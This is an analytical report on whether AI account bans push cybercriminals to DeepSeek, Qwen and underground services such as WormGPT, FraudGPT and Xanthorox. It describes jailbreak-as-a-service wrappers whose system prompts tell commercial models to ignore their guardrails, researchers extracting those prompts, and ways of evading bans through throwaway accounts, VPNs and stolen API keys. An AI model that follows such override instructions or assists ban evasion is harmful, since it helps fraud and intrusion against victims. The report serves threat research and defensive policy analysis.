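# Do AI account bans push attackers to DeepSeek, Qwen and underground models? The evidence from threat-intelligence firms

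## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, close the accounts of people they catch using their chatbots for hacking, fraud or propaganda. A common claim is that these bans relocate misuse without reducing it, because attackers who are banned, or whose requests a chatbot refuses, move to the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen or to AI services that criminals sell to one another. *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen*, an early 2025 blog post by the Israeli security company Check Point, is typical of the evidence behind this claim. It describes criminals "quickly shifting from ChatGPT" to the two Chinese models.

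*Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem*, an issue of the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, states the reasoning most plainly. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware leave no usage log, no safety team watches them, and "there is no account to ban". The newsletter was criticizing a US government decision to suspend access to Anthropic's Mythos model, not the routine banning of abusive users, but the same reasoning applies to both. If it is right, a ban stops the provider from seeing what the attacker does and brings no benefit. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, applies a related idea to policy. It argues that once anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, governments will have less reason to mandate strong guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

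### What a ban stops

In an account ban, a provider ends a user's access after detecting abuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the purpose as "to cut off access to Claude", and that is the only direct effect. The user keeps any code and text the model has already produced, as well as any servers, stolen passwords and accomplices the operation already had.

A banned user may also get back in. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware writers who opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single session, so they lost almost nothing when an account was banned. OpenAI does not allow access from China, yet the propagandists in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) got in through VPNs, services that disguise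 a user's location. Others use someone else's access. An API key is a credential that lets software use a provider's model and charges the key's owner. One extortionist in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) worked for about three weeks on a key stolen from a victim, so banning the extortionist's own account would have made no difference.

Providers know this and sometimes do more than ban individual accounts. When OpenAI acted against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet in August 2026, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Displacement, meaning misuse that continues by other means because one route closed, need not involve another model. The easiest alternative may be a new account with the same provider.

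Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from Anthropic's figure of 1.45 million for the previous six months. This total is not a count of attackers, because Anthropic also bans users for signing up from an unsupported country or being under 18, as Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) notes.

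### Where the model runs

A hosted chatbot runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can log requests, refuse them and block the sender. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers produced by training. It is self-hosted when users run it on their own computers or rented ones. The requests then never reach the developer, who can't see who is using the model or take back the copy.

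A downloaded model usually still has the guardrails its developer trained into it. Users get around them with a jailbreak, which is an input that makes the model ignore them, or by retraining the model until it stops refusing. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that was never trained to refuse or has had its refusals removed. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, separates a model's capability, which sets the upper limit of the threat, from its disposition, meaning what it will do, for whom and on what pretext. Guardrails affect disposition, so an attacker who switches from a guarded model to an uncensored one gets fewer refusals but may lose capability.

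DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, each offer a hosted chatbot and publish weights for download, but they can ban users only from the hosted version. So a report that attackers "used DeepSeek" leaves open whether anyone could have stopped them. DeepSeek could have closed their account if they used its website, but not if they ran the weights on a rented server. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, the Chinese companies do not report criminal use of their products, so outsiders have little evidence of how often they act against it.

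An underground model is an AI service that its sellers market to criminals, such as WormGPT or FraudGPT. It may be an uncensored model running on the seller's machines, or a wrapper, which adds instructions to users' requests and passes them to someone else's model. If a provider hosts that model, the wrapper still relies on an account that the provider can ban.

### Who can see what

Much of the evidence comes from threat-intelligence firms, which are companies or units of companies that study attackers and publish or sell what they learn. Many of them watch criminal forums and chat channels, where they can read what people ask about, boast of and advertise. They cannot tell from a post whether its author ever ran the model in an attack, and they miss people who do not post.

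Cybercriminals can talk about AI far more than it changes what they do. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts covering over 15 years. They found substantial interest in generative AI but very little real disruption of the everyday cybercrime business. Most of the adoption they found was of mainstream products, with bespoke criminal tools playing a smaller part. The study leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime, so its findings don't cover the attackers who worry governments most.

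A researcher who buys access to an underground model to test it can find out whether it works, what it refuses and sometimes which model it is built on, but not how many other customers it has or what they do with it.

Files that attackers leave behind on their own machines, such as scripts, saved prompts and configuration files, are better evidence of use, but they come disproportionately from careless attackers. Investigators who work from the traces of an attack often cannot identify the model. Lee recounts an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents worked over four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. Dream, the Israeli firm that described the attack, could not determine which model drove the agents. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that researchers at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5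 said they could not always identify the model used by Chinese state-affiliated groups.

AI providers have the most detailed record, because they hold the requests themselves. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, a note by the market-research company Forrester, calls AI vendors the only parties with sufficient visibility into how attackers try to use AI models. But each vendor sees only the use of its own model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* acknowledges that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". This is a problem for studying displacement, because the log of a banned account ends just when the attacker would start looking for an alternative.

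A provider can see only the misuse it has learned to detect, even in its own logs. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts they knew enough about to classify the techniques used. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. What users type is also not always true. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI says it could not verify its main evidence for one romance scam's income, which was the scammers' own inputs.

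Threat-intelligence firms and AI providers both have a commercial interest in what they report. The firms often belong to companies that sell protection, which gain when a threat looks new, growing and beyond the AI providers' control. Check Point's post ends by urging organisations to implement proactive defences, which Check Point sells, though that does not make its observations false. Providers gain when their bans look effective, and their wording tends to suggest that they are. On Anthropic's page, the step headed "Disrupt" consists of banning the accounts involved. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) counts over 40 networks that OpenAI had "disrupted and reported" since February 2024, but this is a measure of enforcement and does not show how many of those networks stopped operating. OpenAI also competes with the Chinese models that attackers are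 said to move to, and its June 2026 report concerned propaganda against American data centres and, in part, against OpenAI itself.

### Four links

The claim sounds like one proposition but contains four, and evidence for an earlier one does not establish a later one:

1. Attackers take an interest in another model.
2. They use it for real work.
3. They moved to it because of a ban or a refusal.
4. Total harm did not fall as a result.

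Forum posts are enough to support the first link. The second requires evidence of actual use from files on an attacker's machine, a victim's forensic records, or the logs of whoever hosts the second model. According to Bloomberg, TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had handed routine tasks to AI, including DeepSeek, and were using AI to develop advanced malware. If TeamT5 is right, the second link holds for those groups.

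Attackers' use of DeepSeek, Qwen or underground models would not by itself show that bans drove them there. TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity with Chinese hackers to its performance and the ease of customising it. Criminals, like other users, may also switch for price or privacy. Resilient Cyber lists the cost of hosted models and the wish to keep data in-house among the forces that would drive users to open-weight models whatever governments did. Attackers may also add a second model without giving up the first, as OpenAI warned in its February 2026 report that they may use different models at different points in the same operation. Some attackers even choose ChatGPT when DeepSeek and Qwen are available. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report were in China and used a VPN to reach ChatGPT, and OpenAI wrote that it could not determine why they chose it.

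Good evidence for the third link would show the same attacker using one model, being banned on a known date, and using another model soon afterwards, ideally with a message giving the ban as the reason. It would also help to know how many attackers who kept their accounts started using another model in the same months. If they did so just as often, the ban explains little.

Many reports also treat bans and refusals as the same thing. When a model refuses a request, the user keeps the account and can reword the request, break it into innocent-looking pieces or try a jailbreak. A ban ends all use of the account, including for harmless tasks that no guardrail would block. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to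 edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Only then did OpenAI ban the account. The case is evidence that an operation survived a refusal, but not evidence of what the ban achieved.

The fourth link concerns how much total misuse falls after a ban. Let *d* be the share of the banned attackers' activity that resumes elsewhere, and *r* the harm that activity does there as a fraction of the harm it did before. The net reduction, after counting what the ban displaced, is then 1 − *d* × *r* of the attackers' earlier harm. As an invented example, if 70% of the activity resumes at 80% of its former effect, harm falls by 44%. A ban can therefore prevent almost half the harm even when most of the activity moves elsewhere. Bans relocate misuse with little or no reduction only if *d* × *r* is close to 1.

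It could exceed 1 if attackers last longer and do more when nobody is watching them, which is the worry behind Resilient Cyber's remark about the missing account. But the substitute is usually somewhat worse or more trouble to run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Resilient Cyber's own example of a dangerous open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, needs a rack of data-centre chips to run locally, although the newsletter relays a prediction that sellers will soon rent out access to such models with no questions asked. Hughes and colleagues report encouraging evidence that guardrails are limiting the growth of new AI-related harms, which would be surprising if every refused user found an equally good replacement. However, their finding is about refusals and can't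 simply be applied to bans.

A rise in total attacks does not settle the fourth link either. TeamT5 says the groups it follows have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. To judge from that figure whether bans work, we would need to know how many attacks the same groups would have carried out if they had also had access to ChatGPT and Claude.

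## What did Check Point see in DeepSeek and Qwen, and did the shift last?

Check Point published its post in early 2025, soon after the two Chinese models launched, and supported it with four examples. Criminals had used Qwen to create infostealers, which collect passwords and other personal data from infected computers. Forum users were sharing prompts for jailbreaking DeepSeek. Others were discussing how to use DeepSeek to get past banks' anti-fraud checks. Spammers were using ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to fix and improve bulk-mailing scripts.

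The post has screenshots but no counts. Check Point did not report how many people had tried the Chinese models, how many forums its researchers had read, or how many users had given up ChatGPT. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether users were generally moving away from ChatGPT or a handful were trying something new.

Sharing prompts and discussing anti-fraud checks show interest, the first of the four links. The infostealers and spam scripts are closer to operational use, though Check Point described no victims of either. The spam case is weak evidence of a shift because the spammers added two models but kept using ChatGPT.

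Check Point's post never mentions account bans and instead attributes the shift to how readily the models refuse harmful requests. It says OpenAI had spent two years building defences against abuse, while the newer models "appear to offer little resistance to misuse" and so attracted low-skilled attackers in particular. But the post also says uncensored versions of ChatGPT were already available online. If criminals could easily get those, they had less reason to leave ChatGPT because of its guardrails.

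Sergey Shykevich, who managed Check Point's threat intelligence group, was more cautious at the company's 2025 conference in Vienna. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development* (2025), he said that criminals were rushing to test the Chinese models and seemed to be experimenting most with Qwen, although DeepSeek got more press. He thought most language models were not yet much good at writing malware. He expected commercial providers to tighten their guardrails as their models improved at coding, and the resulting refusals to push malware writers towards open-weight models.

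Later in 2025, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) ranked ChatGPT and OpenAI's API as still the most popular with criminals, with Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude gaining quickly. It said DeepSeek and Qwen were "changing" this landscape because they had few restrictions and were free to try. The report gave no numbers for its ranking either, but the ranking is hard to reconcile with a quick shift away from ChatGPT a few months earlier. The report also noted that criminals test every new model soon after its release, which would explain much of the early excitement about DeepSeek and Qwen.

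The same report describes a busy market in stolen ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI API keys. One forum user gave away logins for 400 ChatGPT accounts. Criminals wanted these accounts to get around usage limits and stay anonymous, so some evidently did not find DeepSeek's free chatbot a good enough replacement.

### Are DeepSeek's guardrails weaker?

Later tests support Check Point's explanation in the case of DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When its testers applied a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of them, against 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 came out after Check Point's post, but CAISI also tested the original R1 and called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model. The version criminals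 were trying in early 2025 was therefore probably no harder to jailbreak.

CAISI is not a neutral party. The US commerce secretary introduced its findings with the words "American AI dominates". Still, a modest bias in the choice of test would not explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

The evaluation also found that attackers who switch to DeepSeek would get a less capable model. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. This second evaluation covered capability and price, but not whether the model would help attackers.

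Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at DeepSeek's advertised prices, against $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker might well choose DeepSeek for that reason alone. However, those prices are for DeepSeek's hosted service, from which it can ban users.

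Some Chinese models have stronger guardrails than others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, and seemed more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. But when requests had no malicious framing, it helped with all ten tasks that involved writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). These differences between models matter little when users host a model themselves, because they can remove its refusals.

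### The cost and quality of self-hosted models

Bans do appear as a motive in Check Point's later work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026*, published in March 2026, reports that people of all skill levels on criminal forums were looking into self-hosted models to avoid moderation, prevent account bans and keep their activity private. This is some evidence for the third link, since the users gave bans as a reason. But they were mostly planning to avoid future bans, and Check Point did not follow any banned user from one model to another. The uncensored models it names are versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, not of DeepSeek or Qwen.

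Few of these plans worked out well. Forum users estimated that a good local model would cost $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, and take 3 to 12 months to train. They admitted that models "hallucinate a lot" without that investment. Most of their advice was basic, such as writing prompts in English. One seller of hacking tools, who also offered ways around security software, concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive", but still found commercial models useful despite their growing restrictions.

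Check Point supported this with a comparison of how well different models write exploits. It came from RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source project that turns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into a tool for finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini consistently produced code that compiled, at about $0.03 per vulnerability, while RAPTOR's developers marked the output of locally run models as "often broken". This is a fairly weak test, because code can compile and still fail to exploit anything, and the result depends heavily on which local models the developers tried.

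This evidence is also dated, since RAPTOR came out in late 2025 and open-weight models have improved since then. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. So by mid-2026 the best open-weight models were much better than the forum users' complaints suggest, though the hardware they needed was still an obstacle.

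The digest also contains a rare account of bans from the people they target. When users asked how to jailbreak Claude, others told them that the easy public prompts were gone and that new ones were expensive to develop because Anthropic eventually terminated the accounts. Check Point found that users generally responded by comparing commercial providers, recommending those they thought less strict, and breaking requests into smaller pieces, "rather than migrating to self-hosted infrastructure". Moving to a less strict provider is also displacement, but that provider can still ban the user.

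### Chinese products in real attacks

The digest's main example of AI-assisted malware involves a Chinese product, though not DeepSeek or Qwen. VoidLink is a toolkit for controlling hacked Linux servers, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. Check Point's researchers first thought a team had built it, but files the developer accidentally exposed showed that one person had made it with TRAE SOLO, the paid tier of a coding tool from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Working from the developer's detailed specifications, the AI agent produced over 88,000 lines of code in under a week, although the plan had allowed 30 weeks for three teams.

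VoidLink's developer therefore chose a paid, hosted service, which ByteDance could have cut off if it had noticed the misuse. Check Point reports nothing to suggest that the developer had been banned elsewhere. Without the exposed files, the researchers would not have known that AI was involved. The digest does not name the model that TRAE SOLO was using.

Leaked chats from a ransomware group give a better view of how criminals choose between models. The Gentlemen rent out software that encrypts victims' files for ransom, and they listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026. Someone leaked part of the group's internal chats in May, and Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) analyses them. In the chats, the administrator named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and "Emi" as the most effective models for the work, especially coding and technical questions. A couple of months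 later, another member recommended a version of Qwen 3.5 with its restrictions removed, promising "Zero refusals". KELA (2026), another threat-intelligence firm, read the same leak and also found the group discussing Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for coding, along with Baidu's Ernie, which may be the "Emi" in Check Point's report.

In this case, more than a year after the original post, criminals did prefer Chinese models, but why is less clear. The May analysis and Check Point's annual report two months later give different reasons, and neither mentions a ban. In the May analysis, the administrator's stated reason is effectiveness. In the annual report, Check Point wrote that the group preferred these models because they were less restricted, and that the group's real question was which commercial tool had the weakest guardrails. That explanation fits the recommendation of the uncensored Qwen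 but goes beyond what the administrator is reported to have said.

The group also discussed running an uncensored model on its own machines to sort through stolen data. The member who suggested it admitted having "no idea how to do that". Check Point had only about 44 megabytes of a leak that seems to total 16 gigabytes, so the group may have got further than these chats show.

State hackers have used Qwen as well. In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found new malware in phishing emails to government officials and called it LAMEHUG. It is the same program as PROMPTSTEAL, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the malware contained task descriptions, sent them to a Qwen coding model, and ran the commands it received on the victim's computer. Those commands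 gathered information about the machine and searched its folders for documents to steal. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the attack to the Russian state group APT28 with moderate confidence.

LAMEHUG is good evidence for the second link, because investigators recovered the malware and could see which model it called. The attackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models, instead of hosting it themselves, so Hugging Face could block their access. It was not known how well the approach worked, and nothing published about the case suggests that a ban led APT28 to Qwen.

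### Did Check Point change its mind?

By July 2026 the company had much more information, and its judgement was the same as in March. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes three routes to AI, the most common being abuse of commercial models through ordinary or stolen accounts. It calls self-hosting "more aspirational than practical" and says interest in underground models had peaked and then declined. According to the report, attackers host models such as Qwen and Kimi themselves to avoid bans, safety checks and activity logs, but most of those who tried self-hosting went back to mainstream commercial tools despite the risks. As in 2025, Check Point gives no percentages.

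Check Point uses "commercial" for the hosted versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen as well as American services, so the finding doesn't show how many attackers moved from ChatGPT to a Chinese chatbot. It does suggest that most stayed on services whose operators could ban them.

Criminals still used American models in some of the most serious cases. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker used Claude Code for the intrusions and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got around its guardrails and kept using it.

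Other criminals divided the work between models, as the spammers of early 2025 had. EvilTokens, a phishing service sold to criminals, used Meta's open-weight Llama models to search stolen email and write fraudulent messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate. According to Check Point, the operators kept the riskiest work away from OpenAI because OpenAI monitors use more closely. If so, enforcement changed which model they used, but only for part of the job. They ran the Llama models through Groq, a hosting company that could also cut off their access.

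Stolen API keys are another reason bans need not push attackers towards open-weight models. The operator of one hacking campaign, Bissa Scanner, collected more than 30,000 configuration files from other people's servers and searched them for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and other services. A stolen key gives access without registration, and Check Point considers this access harder for a provider to revoke.

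Check Point has only a partial view. Every operation in its May digest came to light because the attacker made a mistake or an AI provider was watching. The company acknowledges that attacks through stolen keys or self-hosted models can escape notice, so it may underestimate self-hosting. The forum posts do not depend on provider monitoring, and there too the people who had tried local models were mostly disappointed. But Check Point also warns that the most capable attackers leave far fewer traces on forums, and they are the most likely to get a self-hosted model working.

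## What do WormGPT, FraudGPT and their successors run on?

Criminals who find self-hosting too difficult can pay for an underground model, usually by subscription and with a promise of privacy. An AI provider can cut off such a service only if the service is a wrapper around a model the provider hosts, and sellers often hide or misstate which model they use.

### WormGPT

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language forum for hackers. SlashNext, which sells protection against malicious email, got access and published a report in July that also appeared on Security Boulevard as *WormGPT*. In the only test the report describes, the researchers told WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive". They did not report comparing the email with one from ChatGPT or a human fraudster, or trying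 it on anyone.

SlashNext identified WormGPT's underlying model as GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. The seller claimed to have trained it further on data about malware but kept the data secret. Anyone could download GPT-J, so WormGPT did not need an account that an AI provider could ban.

On 8 August 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs identified WormGPT's maker as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said about 200 customers had paid for it (Krebs on Security, 2023). Morais said anyone who tested WormGPT could see it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or even from a jailbroken ChatGPT, though he thought its large dataset gave it an edge. By then he had made WormGPT block requests about ransomware and financial crime, and he was working on blocking the kind of invoice fraud that SlashNext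 had tested.

The project closed the same day, and its makers blamed media exposure, according to Vitaly Simonovich of the network-security company Cato Networks (*Cato CTRL Threat Research*, 2025). Publicity therefore ended WormGPT, which no AI provider could have shut down.

WormGPT's income was modest. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency payments to two of its addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023, more than a month past its announced closure. Some of those buyers probably never received access. The researchers paid for it and got nothing, and other buyers made the same complaint on forums.

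### FraudGPT

FraudGPT appeared in July 2023 at about €90 a month. Its advertisements offered undetectable malware, phishing pages, checks on stolen card numbers and help finding websites where stolen cards would work. Lin and colleagues paid for it too and again received nothing.

In 2025, researchers at Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-intelligence arm, tried to get access to FraudGPT by contacting its seller, CanadianKingpin12, on the messaging app Telegram. After long negotiation, the seller gave them a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to buy a "crack" for FraudGPT's own login page. Talos concluded that the seller had no working product, and found other people who had lost money the same way.

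Neither team could find out what FraudGPT ran on, or whether it ran at all. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market overview by another security company, describes FraudGPT as an enduring part of the underground economy that now consists of basic wrappers around commercial models. Rapid7 does not describe testing it. Both accounts could be right if other sellers have since taken over the name. Still, an advertisement for FraudGPT is poor evidence that a banned attacker could have switched to it.

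According to Talos, criminals can run an uncensored model themselves, buy access to a model that other criminals have built, or jailbreak a mainstream one. It found that many choose jailbreaking, because good uncensored models need more computing power than most people have and the market for criminal models is full of fraud. Talos gave no figures for this, but Check Point's reading of the forums in 2026 suggests the same.

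### The models behind the 2023 market

Lin and colleagues did the most systematic study of what these products run on. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 AI services for sale. They bought seven of these and got two more as free samples. Two of the nine, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts. To identify the models behind the other seven, they read source code where they had it, watched network traffic, and trained a classifier to recognise each model's style of answer.

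| Service | Model | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Working |
| BadGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Website down |
| EscapeGPT | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Website down |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| WolfGPT | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Working |

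Only FreedomGPT ran on an open-weight model. The sellers of DarkGPT advertised that "Censorship is completely disabled here", and Lin and colleagues classed the two Davinci models, which ran on OpenAI's computers, as uncensored because they answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. When OpenAI retired these models in January 2024, three criminal products stopped working. As far as the study reports, the retirement had nothing to do with crime.

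The researchers also found 198 free chatbots that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Users had built them on Poe and FlowGPT, two platforms for sharing custom chatbots. All but two ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and 174 of them used GPT-3.5. On FlowGPT, they were used nearly three times as much, on average, as a sample of 100 popular harmless chatbots. A criminal looking for an alternative to ChatGPT in 2023 was therefore likely to end up using an OpenAI model through somebody else's account.

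Companies could have stopped much of this but mostly did not. XXXGPT had a demonstration chatbot on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, in breach of the platform's rules. The researchers reported their findings to Poe and FlowGPT in the autumn of 2023. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots they had found on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

The products were not very good either. Several wrote code that compiled and evaded antivirus scanners, but when the researchers asked for attacks on two specific software flaws, none of the 22 programs that compiled worked. In a test, 83 people recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails. The Davinci models were better than the two open-weight models in the study at writing malicious code and phishing material, which gave sellers a practical reason to stay with a commercial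 provider. These results are from 2023 models and are weak evidence of what a wrapper can do now.

TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, saw the same turn towards commercial models. *Back to the Hype* recalled that WormGPT had been the only criminal offering that appeared to be a real model trained on malicious data. The newer trend was "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which sellers charge for access to a commercial model whose guardrails they have already bypassed. TrendAI thought customers wanted this because ChatGPT refused malicious requests and because they feared that using it directly would expose them. Fear of exposure is closer to fear of a ban than frustration with refusals is, but it doesn't show that anyone turned to these services after being banned.

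### Later products called WormGPT

After the original WormGPT closed, other sellers took over its name. Simonovich gained access to two of the new versions, both Telegram chatbots. A user called xzin0vich advertised one on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024, and a user called keanu advertised the other there in February 2025. Both chatbots wrote phishing emails and a script for stealing Windows passwords.

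Simonovich then used jailbreaks to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a seller adds before each customer's request. Keanu's chatbot responded that it was based on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, and its instructions were to ignore Grok's guardrails. Simonovich concluded that keanu was sending customers' requests to Grok through xAI's API. A few days later, he extracted a different prompt, in which the seller had added orders not to reveal the instructions.

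xzin0vich's chatbot had instructions that it "should not answer the standard Mixtral model" and should always reply in "WormGPT mode". Mixtral is made by the French company Mistral. When pressed further, the chatbot also produced technical details that matched Mixtral's design, such as how many of its specialised sub-networks process each piece of text. Simonovich was highly confident in the match.

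A chatbot's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence by itself. Language models sometimes name the wrong model, and a seller can instruct one to give a false answer. Mixtral's design is public, so another model could have repeated the technical details. The leaked instructions are better evidence, because the sellers wrote them to control the chatbot and tried to hide at least one set from customers. A seller would have little reason to tell a model to stop behaving like Mixtral unless it was Mixtral.

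Neither xAI nor Mistral has confirmed these findings, and neither answered a reporter's request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. Simonovich does not describe seeing any requests reach xAI. Mistral has published Mixtral's weights, so xzin0vich could have been using either a hosted service or a downloaded copy, and Simonovich does not say which.

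Unit 42, the threat-intelligence arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two more products in November 2025. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. WormGPT 4 produced a working script when asked to lock every PDF file on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note demanding a payment that doubled after 72 hours. Its makers would not say whether they were just jailbreaking someone else's model, and Unit 42 did not determine whether they were.

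KawaiiGPT was free to download from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and its makers claimed it had over 500 registered users. It wrote phishing emails and simple scripts for stealing files. The makers also said it was a custom-built model, and Unit 42 repeated that claim without endorsing it. Two months later, in January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho identified it in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* as a wrapper that relied on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, another Chinese model. They don't explain how they know this, but it is consistent with how quickly Unit 42 got KawaiiGPT running. Setup took under five minutes, which would be very fast for a large model on an ordinary computer.

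If they are right, a banned user who switches to an "underground model" may be using a Chinese one. For example, someone who leaves ChatGPT for KawaiiGPT may be sending requests to DeepSeek and Google, both of which can refuse them.

### Xanthorox

Xanthorox is the best-documented case, because the provider confirmed what it ran on. Its developer announced it in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. The web version cost $300 a month. Unlike WormGPT's imitators, Xanthorox supposedly used no commercial AI. In spring 2025, SlashNext described it as five separate models on private servers that the seller controlled. Hackread's *Xanthorox AI Surfaces on Dark Web as Full Spectrum Hacking Assistant* reported this description, and the trade press repeated it.

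Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of Trend Micro then tested Xanthorox for *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked for a program to run hidden malicious code and another to disguise JavaScript, and got clear, effective code both times. But Xanthorox had no information about fairly recent software flaws and could not search the internet. The researchers also easily extracted its system prompt, much of which was a jailbreak instructing the model to disregard rules and morals. This was odd, because someone who controls their own model can use one that does not refuse. When asked what it was, the chatbot repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's computers.

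Up to this point Trend Micro had the same sort of evidence as Simonovich, but it also sent its findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in breach of the company's rules. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, connected by open-source tools. Google said it had disabled all the accounts and projects it had identified as belonging to Xanthorox.

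Google's monitoring may have made Xanthorox worse even before the ban. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer left out internet access because visits to malicious sites could have alerted Google. The developer also threatened to cut off customers who made phishing sites. If the researchers are right about internet access, a provider's rules still restricted customers who paid $300 a month to avoid them.

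The ban did not obviously put Xanthorox out of business. Rapid7 was still showing Xanthorox's prices and website in June 2026, four months after Google's announcement, though it did not test whether the product worked or say which models it was using by then. A seller with several model suppliers can keep operating after losing one. Nobody has published tests of Xanthorox from before and after the ban, which would be needed to find out how much its customers lost.

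### Stolen and resold API keys

A wrapper needs steady access to commercial models, and a seller who pays for it leaves a billing record. Stolen API keys provide access without that record, because the key's owner gets the bill and appears to be the user. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in such keys. Thieves often take them from open-source programs that manage access to several AI services. Two of these, One API and New API, are popular in countries that censor the internet, and attackers break into badly secured copies through default passwords and known flaws.

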